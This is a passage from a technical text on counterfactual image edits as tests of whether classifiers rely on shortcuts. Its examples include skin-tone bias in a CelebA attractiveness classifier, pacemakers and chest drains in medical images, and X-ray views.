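A developer who already suspects a particular factor can change only that factor and check whether the prediction changes, without having to search for a change that flips it. This directly tests the counterfactual invariance that Veitch and colleagues defined.

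Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma do this in *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* (2022) with ImageCFGen, a GAN with an added encoder. It uses a causal graph of the attributes and follows the usual steps of abduction, action and prediction. The generator doesn't reproduce photographs perfectly, so they compare each edited picture with an unedited reconstruction from the same noise. Both have the same flaws, which largely cancel out.

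They tested a classifier that labels CelebA faces as attractive or not. Their measure of bias is the share of predictions that change to "attractive" minus the share that change away from it. Giving people black hair and pale skin changed 18.0% of the predictions, and 93.7% of those changes were towards "attractive", so the bias was about 0.16. Black hair alone gave 0.018, so nearly all of the effect came from the skin. With brown hair, pale skin raised the bias from 0.041 to 0.164, and with blond hair from −0.020 to 0.073. (The paper's text reverses the direction for blond hair, but its table agrees with its formula.)

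This measure of bias can be zero even when a classifier is far from invariant, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Brightening the pictures changed 19.2% of the predictions, more than any edit to hair or skin, but the bias was only −0.001 because about as many moved in each direction. The share of changed predictions therefore belongs in the report as well.

The test also doesn't show whether skin tone is spurious. The label "attractive" records somebody's judgement, and if pale skin influenced that judgement, skin tone is one of the label's causes and belongs to C. A developer might still reject the classifier's behaviour as unfair. Dash and colleagues describe the method as an early prototype that depends on an accurate causal graph and isn't ready for deployment.

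### Pacemakers, chest drains and X-ray views

Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, used diffusion models to apply this kind of test to medical images. They added or removed a suspected shortcut, such as a pacemaker in a chest X-ray. To check that the test works, they trained classifiers on data in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the positive cases had the shortcut, where 50% means no correlation. The table shows the average change in predicted probability, on a scale from 0 to 1.

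| Label (suspected shortcut) | 100% | 75% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart (pacemaker) | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Collapsed lung (chest drain) | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Malignant skin lesion (ruler) | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Age (smile) | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

The change grows with the correlation in all four cases, so the test detects what it should. But it isn't zero for the classifiers trained on balanced data. When increases and decreases could cancel, the average change for pacemakers in the balanced case was only about 0.01 to 0.02, so the 0.12 seems to be mostly noise. A single value of 0.12 from an unknown classifier would be hard to interpret without a balanced classifier to compare it with.

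The generator can also reproduce the correlation that the test is meant to detect. If pacemakers and enlarged hearts often occur together in its training data, it may enlarge the heart when it adds a pacemaker, and even a classifier that ignores pacemakers would then correctly change its prediction. Weng and colleagues reduce this risk by training the network that guides their medical edits only on diseased patients and by confining each edit to a small region. They acknowledge that some edits still change more than they should.

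*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal and colleagues, 2026) tests a factor that affects the whole image. Radiographers use one view for patients who can stand and another for patients lying down. The researchers trained ten classifiers to detect pleural effusion, with increasingly strong correlations between effusion and view. Changing the view altered 11% of the predictions when there was no correlation and 47% when it was strongest. The classifiers' AUC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84 throughout and did not reveal this greater reliance on the view.

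Here too, the 11% is a baseline, not evidence of a shortcut. In a separate evaluation of the generator, another classifier recovered the original effusion status from 72.6% of images after a change of view, 80.7% after a change of sex and 82.7% after a change of age, so changing the view may also have altered some signs of effusion. The rise from 11% to 47% is harder to explain this way, provided that the ten classifiers received comparable edits.

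Xing and colleagues also trained classifiers on images with the view changed, which kept the share of altered predictions at 11.5% even with the strongest correlation. But the same method produced the edits for both training and testing, so a classifier might have learned to ignore that method's version of a view change without learning to ignore a real one.

### When changing the object should also change the background

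Keeping S fixed can also be implausible. In the graph that Qiao and colleagues use, C has no influence on S, so a camel can replace the cow while the grass stays. But patients with a large effusion are less mobile, so radiographers are more likely to image them lying down. Xing and colleagues therefore try a graph with an arrow from effusion to view. Under that graph, giving a healthy patient an effusion can also change the view.

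An edit that keeps the view instead shows how the X-ray would look if the patient had an effusion and the radiographer had still used the same view. In the cases where the graph implied a new view, both kinds of edit showed the effusion equally well, with an accuracy of 0.827, but the edits that changed the view were less realistic and harder to reverse.

Changing the view along with the effusion, as the arrow in the causal graph implies, gives a better answer about the patient. But it is a worse test of the classifier, because if the prediction flips, we can't tell which change was responsible.

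### Reporting both kinds of edit

Changing only C or only S for the same photograph separates their influences. The half-hidden cow illustrates this for four two-pixel classifiers. With the noise fixed, changing C gives a camel on the same grass, with pixel values (−1.6, 1.1), and changing S gives the same cow on sand, with pixel values (0.4, −0.9). The scores are in brackets.

| Weights (animal, ground) | Original | Camel on grass | Cow on sand |
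|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | cow (2.3) | camel (−3.7) | cow (0.3) |
| (2, 1) | cow (1.9) | camel (−2.1) | camel (−0.1) |
| (1, 2) | cow (2.6) | cow (0.6) | camel (−1.4) |
| (0, 1) | cow (1.1) | cow (1.1) | camel (−0.9) |

Each edited picture has a correct answer, so a report can give an error rate for each kind of edit. An explanation that keeps the ground fixed would show the camel on grass. The classifiers with weights (3, 1) and (2, 1) look equally good on that picture and differ only on the cow on sand. The last two classifiers give the same answers, but their scores show that one responds to the animal and the other doesn't. Even the classifier that gets everything right loses most of its score on sand, so it would fail on a slightly fainter cow.

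Edits to C are useful to a doctor who wants to know what would have to be different about a patient for the prediction to change, as is the number of cases in which no such edit worked. A developer who wants to measure the effect of a factor they already suspect can use edits to S. Neither kind of edit helps find a shortcut that nobody has thought of, because somebody has to name S first or trust an autoencoder to find it. To find such a shortcut, the search has to be free to change anything, and people have to sort the results.

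Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, separate "true" counterfactuals from "false" ones, in which the prediction flips through a non-causal feature, and treat the false ones as possible signs of a shortcut. The teacher in the training method described earlier applies the same distinction when it classifies an edited picture as keeping or changing its label. When Delzer and Bender compared correction methods on small, strongly biased datasets, retraining on these edited pictures was the most consistently effective, though Bender also helped to develop that method. The false counterfactuals that CECAS tries to avoid producing were thus the most useful pictures for correcting the classifier.
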